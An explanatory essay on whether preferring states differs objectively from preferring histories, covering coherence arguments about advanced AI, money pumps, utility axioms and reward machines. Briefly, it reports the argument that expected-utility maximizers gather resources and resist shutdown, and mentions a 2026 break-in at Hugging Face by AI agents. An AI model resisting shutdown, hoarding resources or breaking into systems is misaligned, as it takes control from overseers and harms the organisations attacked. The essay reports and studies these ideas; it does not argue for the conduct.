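# State augmentation: is the difference between preferring states and preferring histories objective?

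## States, histories and the dispute over what utility is about

State augmentation redescribes a decision problem by including how an outcome came about in the description of the outcome. For example, a runner may want a medal only if she won it fairly. If "medal, fairly won" and "medal, won by cheating" count as different outcomes, her preference becomes a preference over outcomes alone. So when people call one agent's preferences "state-based" and another's "history-based", they may be describing a difference between the agents, or only a difference in how the states are written down.

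Most of the recent interest in the question comes from artificial intelligence theory, where a well-known argument about how capable machines will behave depends on the answer.

### Decision processes and utility

In a decision process, an agent moves through states, which are the situations it may be in, by taking actions. Each state allows certain actions, and transition rules give the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts. Suppose a trader at a fruit stall has an apple and 100 cents. For a fee of one cent, the stallholder will always give her a quince for an apple, a pear for a quince, or an apple for a pear. Her state is the fruit and money she has, and her actions are to accept or decline the swap. If she accepts the first offer, she moves from (apple, 100) to (quince, 99), and if she declines, she stays at (apple, 100).

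A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does. The simplest policies assign an action to each state, but a policy may also depend on the whole history, the sequence of situations and actions that led to the present. "Trajectory" means the same as "history", and a complete trajectory runs to the end of the period under consideration.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the decision rule, which is to take the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is the sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. Suppose a customer values a pear at 10, an apple at 6 and a quince at 0, and someone offers to exchange her apple for a closed box that holds a pear with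 probability 0.7 and a quince with probability 0.3. The box is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 to her, so she gives up the apple.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. N outcomes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and infinitely many gambles, but N numbers are enough to determine the agent's preferences among all of them. The proof works for any set of outcomes. An outcome can be the state in which a trajectory ends, which gives a final-state utility, or the whole trajectory, which gives a trajectory utility. The theorem applies equally to both, and the rest of the dispute arises from this freedom to choose.

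### The claim about capable agents

The reason usually given for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will lose things it values. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the apple's number would have to exceed the pear's, the pear's the quince's, and the quince's the apple's. If she starts with an apple and a dollar, she will pay a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple, which leaves her with an apple and 97 cents. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

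Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded from arguments of this kind that machines more capable than people should look to humans like maximizers of expected utility. Such a machine could spot any flaw in its choices that human observers could spot, and it would have reason to repair it, though it might leave a flaw alone if the repair would set it back more than the flaw does. Others added that expected utility maximizers tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

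An agent may keep inconsistent preferences even if it would lose by them. According to AI Impacts, losses reshape an agent only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the loss moves it to change, and it can alter its own preferences.

### Shah's objection

The objection about states and histories is more fundamental because it is only to the argument's conclusion. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that a capable agent would look like an expected-utility maximizer but replied that everything else looks like one too.

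His construction builds a utility function to fit any policy. The function assigns 1 to a complete trajectory if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken given the history up to that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to score 1, the highest possible value, whatever the transition rules and however chance events turn out, so the policy maximizes expected utility. For a randomized policy, the function can count any action the policy might have selected.

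As Shah words it, the agent gets a point for each time step at which it follows the policy, which works only if the process never stops early. If a policy leaves a ten-step game at the first step, an agent that follows it scores one point. An agent maximizing its total would instead disobey once, stay, and score nine. Giving the whole trajectory a single score avoids this problem.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the objection with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Some utility function makes each twitch the best action, given the entire history of the world up to that moment. Grace also describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could boast that it had pumped her for two fares and left her where she began, but she wouldn't mind, because she wanted to spend a few days in Paris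 and then go home. The fruit trader can likewise say that she wanted her round of swaps.

The objection is that the claim has no empirical content. A claim has empirical content to the extent that it rules out some behaviour. "The trader will decline the quince" has some, because it would be false if she accepted. "The trader maximizes expected utility, for some utility function over complete trajectories" has none, because it is compatible with everything she could do at the stall. We therefore cannot use it to predict that she will gather resources or resist being switched off.

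The result is a little narrower than the slogan "any behaviour maximizes some utility function" suggests, because it applies to one policy in one environment. If an experimenter could offer the trader different menus of whole trajectories, and she picked the first trajectory over the second from one menu and the second over the first from another, no single utility function over trajectories would fit both choices. Shah conceded this to a critic, but replied that the original argument assumed nothing about an agent beyond its intelligence, so there were no menus to examine. The concession is also open to challenge, because a defender of the trader could argue that a trajectory chosen from a different menu is a different trajectory.

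### "Over states"

Shah's critics answered that Yudkowsky had never meant utility over trajectories. His examples concern what people end up with, such as fruit, money or lives saved. If the utility is over states, the claim has content again. Suppose the trader cares only about her final state and, all else equal, prefers more money. Then she prefers (apple, 100) to (apple, 97). She could have had the first by declining three times, so accepting three times is a mistake under any utility function of this kind.

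*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a setting of this sort. The current state and action determine the next state, the policy may depend on the state and the time, and only the state at some final time has value. If every final state has the same value, every policy does equally well and the claim is again empty. The claim's content therefore comes from restricting what utility may depend on and from some difference in value among the things it may still depend on.

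Shah did not dispute that a utility function over states would constrain behaviour, but he disputed that anyone had derived one. The theorem allows outcomes to be either states or trajectories, so a person who insists on states has added an assumption that needs a reason from outside the mathematics. There may well be good reasons (people will want machines that achieve things, for instance), but the conclusion then depends mostly on those reasons and much less on the theorem. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), sided broadly with Shah but found the matter more complicated than Shah had allowed. He worked with two definitions of coherence, and later added a note that he was no longer confident that either was useful.

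Even if everyone agreed to define utility over states, a difficulty would remain, because nobody has said how much a state may contain. If the trader's state lists her fruit and her money, the round of swaps is a blunder. If it also lists the number of swaps she has made, she ends in (apple, 97, three swaps), which differs from anything she could have reached by declining, and a utility function over states can rank it highest. Whether the restriction to states excludes her behaviour therefore depends on how her state is described. For this reason, Shah doubted that states would rescue the argument unless they were very coarse and tracked only features that people care about. One defender seems to have anticipated the problem, and proposed a setting in which the environment's state carries no log of the agent's actions. This secures the result, but only by stipulating what may go into a state,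 which is the question in dispute.

Grace defends the coherence argument without restricting utility to states. She thinks Shah shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero, and that it can still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She adds that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its internal workings. In one example, two couples sit in parked cars, one content and the other deadlocked over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike from the street, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the quarrel. In her other example, a software assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 for extra morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for promising that the user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought.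 A trajectory utility could rationalize the sequence. But if the assistant is actually driven by a liking for gym access and for the user's money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, then it has a reason of its own to change.

This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Shah to have shown that coherence never matters, and Grace offers the further step from coherence to goal-directedness as a guess. She also notes that people remain inconsistent in some well-studied choices after hundreds of thousands of years of whatever pressure there is. But her reply still depends on how the goods are described. She grants that a creature which values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, because it is not incoherent. The creature is wasting blue balls if Tuesday's and Wednesday's red balls are the same good, but trading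 sensibly if they are different goods. Her account lets the creature's own preferences settle which is the case, so it presupposes that there is a fact about which distinctions those preferences make.

### The dispute in 2026

The disagreement continues, and in 2026 Yudkowsky wrote that Shah's objection had missed the argument entirely. He argued that grading an AI on later outcomes during training will penalize strategies that run in circles, as evolution does with animals, and will eliminate exotic preferences over histories before they can take hold. He pointed to that year's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents, saying that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

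One respondent separated the claim that the agent cares about outcomes from the claim that an agent which does so will, if competent enough, behave in the dangerous ways. The respondent said Yudkowsky's remarks on training are a good case for the first claim, but that they are a prediction about how companies will train their systems, which does not follow from any coherence theorem. The respondent also expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, so the two largely agreed on the forecast but disagreed about what justified it. The Hugging Face case fits this reading, because it is evidence that some trained agents steer effectively towards results but leaves open whether they also care how they get there.

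The respondent's example was a play stock market in a classroom where every pupil wants the ticker to show a favourite silly number for a while, and none wants to finish with the most pretend money. The pupils would pass up easy profits, and the usual theorems would fail. Another participant objected that pupils who trade for silly numbers soon run out of money and leave the market to those who trade coherently. That may be right about markets, where traders who lose money lose influence, but it is less clear for an AI that nobody is bidding against. The pupils also care about a state of the world, the price on the screen, though it is a temporary state that the standard argument does not count.

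Yudkowsky's sympathizers also disagree about what he meant. Some read him as assigning utility to whole trajectories of the universe, and they exclude the twitching creature by requiring the utility function to be reasonably simple.

A much smaller case raises the problem of description. An agent enters a hall by the front door on some days and by the side door on others. Either way, it can then go into room A or room B. It picks A when it came in by the front door and B when it came in by the side door.

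## What it means for a preference to depend only on the state

The agent in the hall lives in a world with Markov dynamics, which means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of what came before. If it walks towards room A, it reaches room A, whichever door it used. But its preference does depend on the past, because it wants room A if it used the front door and room B if it used the side door. People use "Markov" and "state-based" both for dynamics that depend only on the present state and action and for preferences that depend only on the state, as well as for two other properties. An argument that switches between these meanings can seem to prove more than it does.

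Markov dynamics are a property of the world, while the other three are properties of a preference. A memoryless preference ranks the possible futures from a state the same way regardless of how the agent reached that state. An additive preference ranks trajectories by their total reward, where the reward for each step depends only on that step. A final-state preference ranks trajectories only by their final state.

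### Markov dynamics and memoryless preferences

A preference can be memoryless when the dynamics are not Markov, and the dynamics can be Markov when the preference is not memoryless. Suppose a second agent always prefers room A, in a building where the left-hand corridor leads to room A for people who came in by the front door and to room B for people who came in by the side. Its preference between the rooms is memoryless, but the dynamics are not Markov, because being in the hall and turning left does not determine which room it reaches. Both agents choose which way to turn based on the door they came in by, so an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart.

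Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies consumers in the first agent's position. Their circumstances follow a Markov process, but their patience and attitude to risk depend on what they have consumed and lived through. Someone with expensive habits may get less out of next year's income than someone with modest ones, even if the two face identical prospects. So although the physical state is Markov, the state a planner needs may be the entire history, which gets longer every period. Haskell starts from this problem and gives conditions under which the physical state and a summary of the past are enough.

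### Memorylessness

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) arranged memoryless, additive and final-state preferences in a hierarchy, with one axiom for each level. They start with a decision process that has no rewards or utilities. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The agent has preferences over lotteries, which are gambles whose outcomes are finite trajectories.

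If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a utility function over trajectories represents them. The axioms are transitivity, completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries), independence and continuity, and the last two matter below. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. Continuity means that if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. But the utilities of different trajectories need not follow any pattern, so an agent may have to consult its whole past to choose well.

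Memorylessness supplies the pattern. Write τ·L for the trajectory τ followed by the lottery L, and ≿ for "is at least as good as". The axiom is that for every state s, every trajectory τ that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M.

The agent in the hall violates it if the state is just "in the hall". With ≻ for "is better than", and A and B for the walks from the hall to each room:

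front·A ≻ front·B, so A ≻ B;

side·B ≻ side·A, so B ≻ A.

They cannot both be true. But the proof assumes that the agent's choices express real preferences, because an agent that was indifferent between the rooms could let the door determine its choice without violating anything.

From memorylessness, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a formula for the utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ:

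u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward, m(t) is a positive multiplier, and the empty trajectory has utility 0. The derivation is short. Memorylessness makes the agent's ranking of the lotteries available after t the same whether or not t comes first. So the utility of "t and then L" and the utility of L represent the same preferences, and two such functions can differ only in zero point and unit. The shift in the zero point is r(t), and the change of unit is m(t). Two numbers for each transition now do the work of one number for each trajectory.

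Even when a preference is memoryless, the past can change how much a later choice matters, through the multiplier. Suppose a walker can reach a village by road, worth 1 to her, or by a scenic path, worth 2. There she can dine at a good inn, worth 10, or a plain one, worth 9. The road leaves her appetite alone, so its multiplier is 1, but the path exhausts her, so dinner counts for only a tenth as much. After the path, the good inn brings her total to 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 and the plain inn to 2.9. After the road, the totals are 11 and 10. Her preference is memoryless because she prefers the good inn either way, though by less after the path. But the path and the good inn together (3) are worse than the road and the plain inn (10), although she likes the path more than the road and the good inn more than the plain one.

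If memorylessness and Markov dynamics both hold, and the utilities of endless trajectories are well defined, some best policy depends only on the current state. An agent that has reached s by the trajectory τ wants to maximize the expected value of u(τ) + m(τ)u(τ′), where τ′ is its future and m(τ) is the product of the multipliers so far. Memorylessness lets it ignore u(τ), which it can no longer change, and m(τ), which is positive. Markov dynamics ensure that the probabilities of the possible futures depend on τ only through s. The proof fails for the agent that wants different rooms on different days because its preferences aren't memoryless, and for the agent that always wants room A in the odd building because the building's dynamics aren't Markov.

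### Additivity

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, usually makes a stronger assumption. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. The walker's preference does not fit this hypothesis because it involves multipliers, which a sum does not have.

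The axiom that removes the multipliers is additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in s, let L and M be lotteries that start from s, let N and K be any lotteries, and let p be a probability. Then

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. In words, the agent can exchange one past for another on both sides of a comparison without upsetting it, even if the two sides also contain different prizes that have nothing to do with that past. Memorylessness is the special case in which N and K are the same and one of the pasts is empty.

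To see why m must equal 1, start with something trivial. A coin toss that gives τ on heads and nothing on tails is exactly as good as one that gives nothing on heads and τ on tails. Now put a transition t in front of whatever comes up on heads in each toss. By additivity the tosses remain equally good, so

½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] = ½[r(t) + u(τ)].

So m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), which means m(t) = 1 unless u(τ) = 0. The walker fails this test because, with the scenic path as t and the good inn as τ, the left side is ½ × 3 = 1.5 and the right side is ½ × (2 + 10) = 6.

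Additivity constrains an agent only if its goal ranks whole trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is only to follow a given memoryless policy, a suitable reward always exists, namely +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for each that does not. This is Shah's construction, and it has the same weakness when a process can stop early.

Goals that accept several policies at once are harder to express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount a theorem that Abel and colleagues proved in 2021. In any finite process with Markov dynamics, some division of the policies into good and bad can be expressed by no Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the agent's latest experience. One such goal involves two states and approves of any policy that acts differently in the two. If the actions have no effect on where the agent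 goes, a policy's value is a number for its action in the first state plus a number for its action in the second. To rank (left, right) above (left, left), going right in the second state must add more than going left. To rank (right, left) above (right, right), it must add less. As in the hall, the contradiction arises because the merit of one choice depends on another choice made elsewhere.

### Path-obliviousness

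In chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, only the result counts. In gymnastics, figure skating and diving, the judges score the whole performance. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this contrast to introduce their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, which suits chess and fails for gymnastics. Additivity lets the agent exchange one past for another. Path-obliviousness lets it replace an entire lottery on each side of a comparison, starting state included, provided that the replacements have the same probabilities of ending in each state. It follows that two trajectories with the same beginning and the same end are equally good. If every state is reachable from some one state, utility takes the form

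u(τ) = φ(end) − φ(start),

where φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state.

To derive the formula, we choose a base state from which the agent can reach all others and give it any potential. We then set the potential of each other state s to the base's potential plus the utility of travelling from the base to s. This is well defined because the route doesn't affect the utility. Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so the utility of going from the base to s and on to s′ is the sum of the utilities of the two parts. Subtracting the first part leaves φ(s′) − φ(s), the utility of going from s to s′. The starting state appears in the formula only because the theory treats "nothing has happened yet" as a single outcome with zero utility, wherever the agent is. Among trajectories from the same starting state, φ(start) is constant, so differences in utility depend only on the final state.

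Under this formula, any sequence of states that ends where it began has a total reward of zero. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself for each day's improvement on her previous time. If she does not also penalize slower days, her best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again indefinitely. If she penalizes each slip by as much as she rewards the matching improvement, the cycle gains her nothing, because the rewards and penalties are then differences of potential that cancel.

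This matters for the dispute over money pumps. Suppose the fruit trader's state lists only her fruit and her money, and she enjoys swapping, so that each swap earns a reward of 1. Her preference is additive, and therefore memoryless, and she will go round the circle until her money runs out. Grace's traveller can likewise put a reward on each day in Paris. Neither needs a state that records the past. Only a final-state preference makes the round of swaps a mistake, so Shah's critics need a much stronger assumption about what an agent cares about than that her preferences are "state-based" in the sense of memoryless or additive.

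### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, sought the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, and they did without states of the environment. They fix a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions, and define a history as a sequence of observation–action pairs. A goal is a preference over lotteries of histories. To von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms they add one of their own, *temporal γ-indifference*. For every pair t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries of histories A and B,

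[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A,

where ~ means "is exactly as good as". Written in utilities, and cleared of the fractions, this becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t first shrinks the difference between A and B by the factor γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, an agent with an equal chance of each of two histories does not mind which one t delays. The axiom yields u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), the memoryless formula with γ in place of m.

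The two axioms differ in the values of γ(t) they allow. The axiom with γ(t) doesn't let it exceed 1, so an experience can reduce the importance of what follows but not increase it. Memorylessness allows an aperitif that doubles the pleasure of the rest of the meal, but the axiom with γ(t) does not. That axiom also allows γ(t) to be 0, in which case nothing after t makes any difference, as when a game is over. Memorylessness in its original form excludes this, because an agent that was indifferent to everything after t would have to be indifferent to everything. Bowling and colleagues claim that the axioms become equivalent if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at zero.

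They also use a gambling example to show that the best policy may depend on history. An agent receives 0 or 1 on a fair coin toss, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. It wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a certain total of 1. If the agent subtracts more than two points from the average per unit of variance, choosing the opposite is best, and it has to remember the first reward to do so.

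Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a failure of temporal γ-indifference, but independence fails as well. An agent that scores each option by its average minus three times its variance prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0. If each option is mixed half and half with a certain 0, the first becomes an even chance of 2 or 0, with an average of 1, a variance of 1 and a score of −2. The second still scores 0, so the preference reverses. A best policy that depends on the past therefore does not prove that memory alone is the problem.

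### Without continuity

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that an agent's preferences can be memoryless even when a single number can't represent everything it cares about. They drop the continuity axiom and rely on Melvin Hausner's older theorem that the remaining axioms give a list of utilities in order of priority. The agent compares two options by the first utility, uses the second only to break a tie, and so on, as in alphabetical order. Abel and Ho class such goals as more expressive than Markov reward.

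Memorylessness now yields u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ), where e is an event, r(e) is a list of rewards, and Γ(e) is a matrix that adjusts u(τ), the list of utilities for the rest of the sequence, without changing the order of priority. The axiom explicitly excepts terminal events, for which Γ(e) is zero.

The main application is an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth any gain. This preference violates continuity because no mixture of a good outcome with the catastrophe is exactly as good as a mediocre outcome. A two-entry list is enough to represent it, with safety first and ordinary utility second. For example, an agent moving around a grid gives up a large reward when the route to it is more dangerous, but pursues the reward from another square where both routes are equally dangerous. If the adjustments shrink future utilities at each step, some best policy still looks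 only at the current state. But if a designer imposes a constraint, such as a cap on average risk, the best policy may have to act at random or depend on where the agent started. Constraints violate independence as well as continuity.

### From predicting to preferring

All of these axioms assume that someone has decided which pasts count as the same. Memorylessness and additivity apply to trajectories "that end in state s", and path-obliviousness concerns the probabilities of final states. If the hall's two entrances led into different states, "in the hall by the front" and "in the hall by the side", the two trajectories would not end in the same state and the two-line proof would not apply. Temporal γ-indifference does not mention states, but it depends on what counts as an observation. The agent violates the axiom if it observes only "hall" whichever door it used. If it can see a ticket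 stub from the door in its hand, it does not violate the axiom, because choosing room A with a front-door stub and choosing it with a side-door stub are different observation–action pairs with separate rewards.

A natural candidate for the right state is the one the Markov dynamics already use. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable to suppose that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it also contains everything needed to compare futures. They had to adopt this assumption, memorylessness, as an axiom because their utility theorems use only which trajectories are possible, not the transition probabilities. Two worlds with the same possible trajectories but quite different probabilities therefore allow exactly the same preferences.

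If agents valued only what lies ahead of them, a state sufficient for prediction would also be sufficient for their preferences. The past would matter only as evidence about the future, and the state would already reflect that evidence. But the claim that an agent values only what lies ahead is itself a claim about its preferences, and it is at least as strong as the axiom it is supposed to justify. A runner who won her medal by cheating and one who won it fairly may have the same prospects and be able to forecast them equally well. If she cares which of the two she is, better forecasts will not remove the difference.

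Whether it is a mistake to care about what has already happened depends on what a person wants. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive is making a mistake if she wants only a pleasant evening, since the price of the ticket does nothing for the rest of it. A gymnast who wants to have performed her whole routine well is not making that mistake, because the first half still matters to her goal during the second.

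Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh expect that some goals will not fit a memoryless preference, and they suggest enlarging the state to include more information from the past. But then the dynamics no longer determine what the state includes, because that depends on the preference.

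## How state augmentation works and what it cannot absorb

A designer who does not know which part of the past a preference depends on can put the entire past into the state. This works for every preference that a trajectory utility represents, and the proof is short.

### The whole history as the state

Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). If we treat the history so far, h, which ends in s, as the state, then taking a leads to a longer history, made up of h, a and s′, with the same probability. This probability depends only on h and a, because h includes s, so the enlarged process has Markov dynamics. It would have them even if the original process did not. In the odd building, for example, the whole history and the turn determine which room the agent reaches.

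The next step is to convert the utility of a trajectory into rewards for single transitions. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t after a history h as the change in utility that t brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h followed by t. Take a trajectory of n transitions and let hₖ be the history after the first k of them. The rewards add up to

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀).

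Every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The empty history h₀ has utility 0, so the total reward is the utility of the whole trajectory. This holds for each trajectory, so it also holds on average, and a policy that maximizes expected total reward maximizes expected utility.

Suppose the agent in the hall has a utility of 3 for front-A and side-B, and 0 for the other two combinations. If the unfinished histories "front" and "side" have utility 0, then walking to room A earns 3 after the front door and 0 after the side door, and walking to room B earns 0 after the front door and 3 after the side door. The utilities of unfinished histories cancel, so they don't affect the totals. If "front" had a utility of 1, the agent would earn 1 for entering by the front, then 2 for going to A or −1 for going to B, and the totals would still be 3 and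 0.

Besides making the preference memoryless, the construction turns a preference about the whole route into a preference about the final state. Each history can be reached in only one way, so two trajectories with the same beginning and the same end are the same trajectory, and any preference is automatically path-oblivious. The formula for r is the potential formula from the last section, with u as the potential.

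### The number of states

The drawback is the size of the augmented state space. In a process with 10 states and 4 actions, each step offers 40 combinations of state and action, so ten steps allow up to 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, histories. A program that examined a million histories a second would need more than 300 years to examine them all. If the process never ends, there are infinitely many histories.

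Learning also becomes harder, because a complete history never recurs. An agent that enters the hall for the hundredth time is in a new state, and what it learned on the first 99 visits doesn't automatically apply. For reasons like this, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such rewards.

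### Recording less of the past

Many preferences depend on only a small part of the history. The simplest addition to the state is a clock. Ten states at ten possible times make 100 combinations. An agent whose state includes the time can want to be at the station at noon without wanting to be there at one o'clock.

Adding a running total of rewards to the state can handle risk aversion. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, and it has one choice left, between 5 for certain and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain reward gives a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of ½√11 ≈ 1.66. If it has already earned 100, the certain reward gives √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble ½(√100 + √111) ≈ 10.27. The agent should therefore take the certain reward in the first case and gamble in the second. Its state has to include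 what it has earned, but nothing else about the past matters.

Rewards on the original states can't produce this behaviour in general. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their totals differ only in zero point and unit. Taking a square root changes more than the zero point and unit. They mention an exception for tree-shaped processes, where no two routes lead to the same place, but object that finding the right rewards for a tree takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same rewards would produce different behaviour elsewhere. Treating the history as the state turns every process into a tree and avoids this objection, because an agent can keep a running total in an environment it knows nothing about.

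State augmentation also works for other attitudes to risk. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* studies agents that minimize the certainty equivalent of their total cost, which is the sure cost they would find as bad as the gamble they face. This problem can be solved as an ordinary decision process with a larger state.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, also enlarge the state, but for a measure of risk that looks only at the bad cases. At level 0.5, for example, Average-Value-at-Risk is the average cost over the worse half of the possibilities. Bäuerle and Ott use the fact that it equals the smallest value, over all thresholds s, of

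s + E[(C − s)⁺] / (1 − τ),

where τ is the level, C is the total cost, E is the expected value, and (C − s)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds s, or 0 if it doesn't. For a fixed s, the agent only has to keep the expected excess low, and for that it needs to know how much of the threshold is left. If s is 10 and the first step costs 3, then 7 is left. (If later costs count for less, the agent also divides the remainder by the discount factor.) A search over s then finds the best threshold to start with.

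An agent with several objectives may need to add one number to its state for each. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with a procrastinator. Each day she either works, worth 0.3, or plays, worth 0.5. The value of play halves with each day of delay, but the value of work falls by only a tenth. Working forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, and playing for two days first is worth 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18. So she plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation leads her to play again, so she plays forever, which is worth 1.

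The remedy is to add a weight for each objective to the state and multiply it each day by that objective's discount factor. After one day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she starts work. Because the discount factors in this example are constant, adding the number of days elapsed to the state would work equally well, but it would not be enough if they depended on what she did. With the weights, she keeps acting on the preferences she had on the first day, and Pitis doubts that these should bind her indefinitely.

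Rules about the order of events require a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as events occur. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, express such rules in a logic of past events and give an algorithm that builds the larger state automatically by labeling each original state with a summary of the relevant past.

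Bacchus and colleagues call a labelled process equivalent to the original if every original state has a labelled version to start from, the labelled transitions have the same probabilities as the originals, and matching trajectories earn the same rewards. They prove that every policy for the labelled process then has the same value as the matching policy for the original, so a best policy for one gives a best policy for the other. In the hall example, the agent needs only the labels "front" and "side".

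The number of labels depends on the reward rule. Rewarding an agent for having reached a goal at some time in the past takes a single bit, whereas tracking complete histories would take infinitely many states. If the rule is that Q must be true now and P must have been true two steps ago, four original states can become 12. If the rule is that P must have been true exactly n steps ago, the label has to record whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels, or about a million if n is 20.

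*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) makes the automaton itself available to the learning agent. One of its machines rewards an agent for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine changes its internal state when the agent picks up the coffee, and outputs a reward of 1 if the agent then reaches the office. If the agent steps on a decoration, the task ends with no reward. The reward depends on the machine's internal state as well as on where the agent is, and on nothing else.

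A reward machine has finitely many internal states, so it cannot count an agent's visits to a place when the number of visits can grow without bound. This restriction comes from finite memory, and an unbounded counter would remove it. The fruit trader doesn't need such a counter, because she can afford at most 100 swaps. Ordinary reward machines also output fixed numbers, so they cannot encode noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalizes them to do so. Replacing each noisy reward with its average doesn't change how policies rank by expected reward.

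### Which tasks a richer state repairs

The construction covers every expected-utility preference over the trajectories that actually occur. It covers no others, because the expected sum of any rewards, on any state built from the history, is itself the expected value of some trajectory utility. Of the expected-utility axioms, only continuity can be dropped, because if utility is a list of numbers in order of priority, the same subtraction works for each number. The construction cannot represent a preference that violates independence or that distinguishes between policies that produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities.

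Abel and colleagues provide a good test of this with three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that there is a task in some environment that no reward on the original states can express. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of these sets, and the proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

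With a richer state, rewards can express any consistent ranking of finitely many trajectories. The designer gives each trajectory a number that respects the ranking and derives the rewards from these numbers. Abel and colleagues mention the task of reaching a goal safely in fewer than thirty steps, or else a subgoal in fewer than twenty. For this task, the state must include a clock and a record of whether the agent has reached the subgoal or done anything unsafe.

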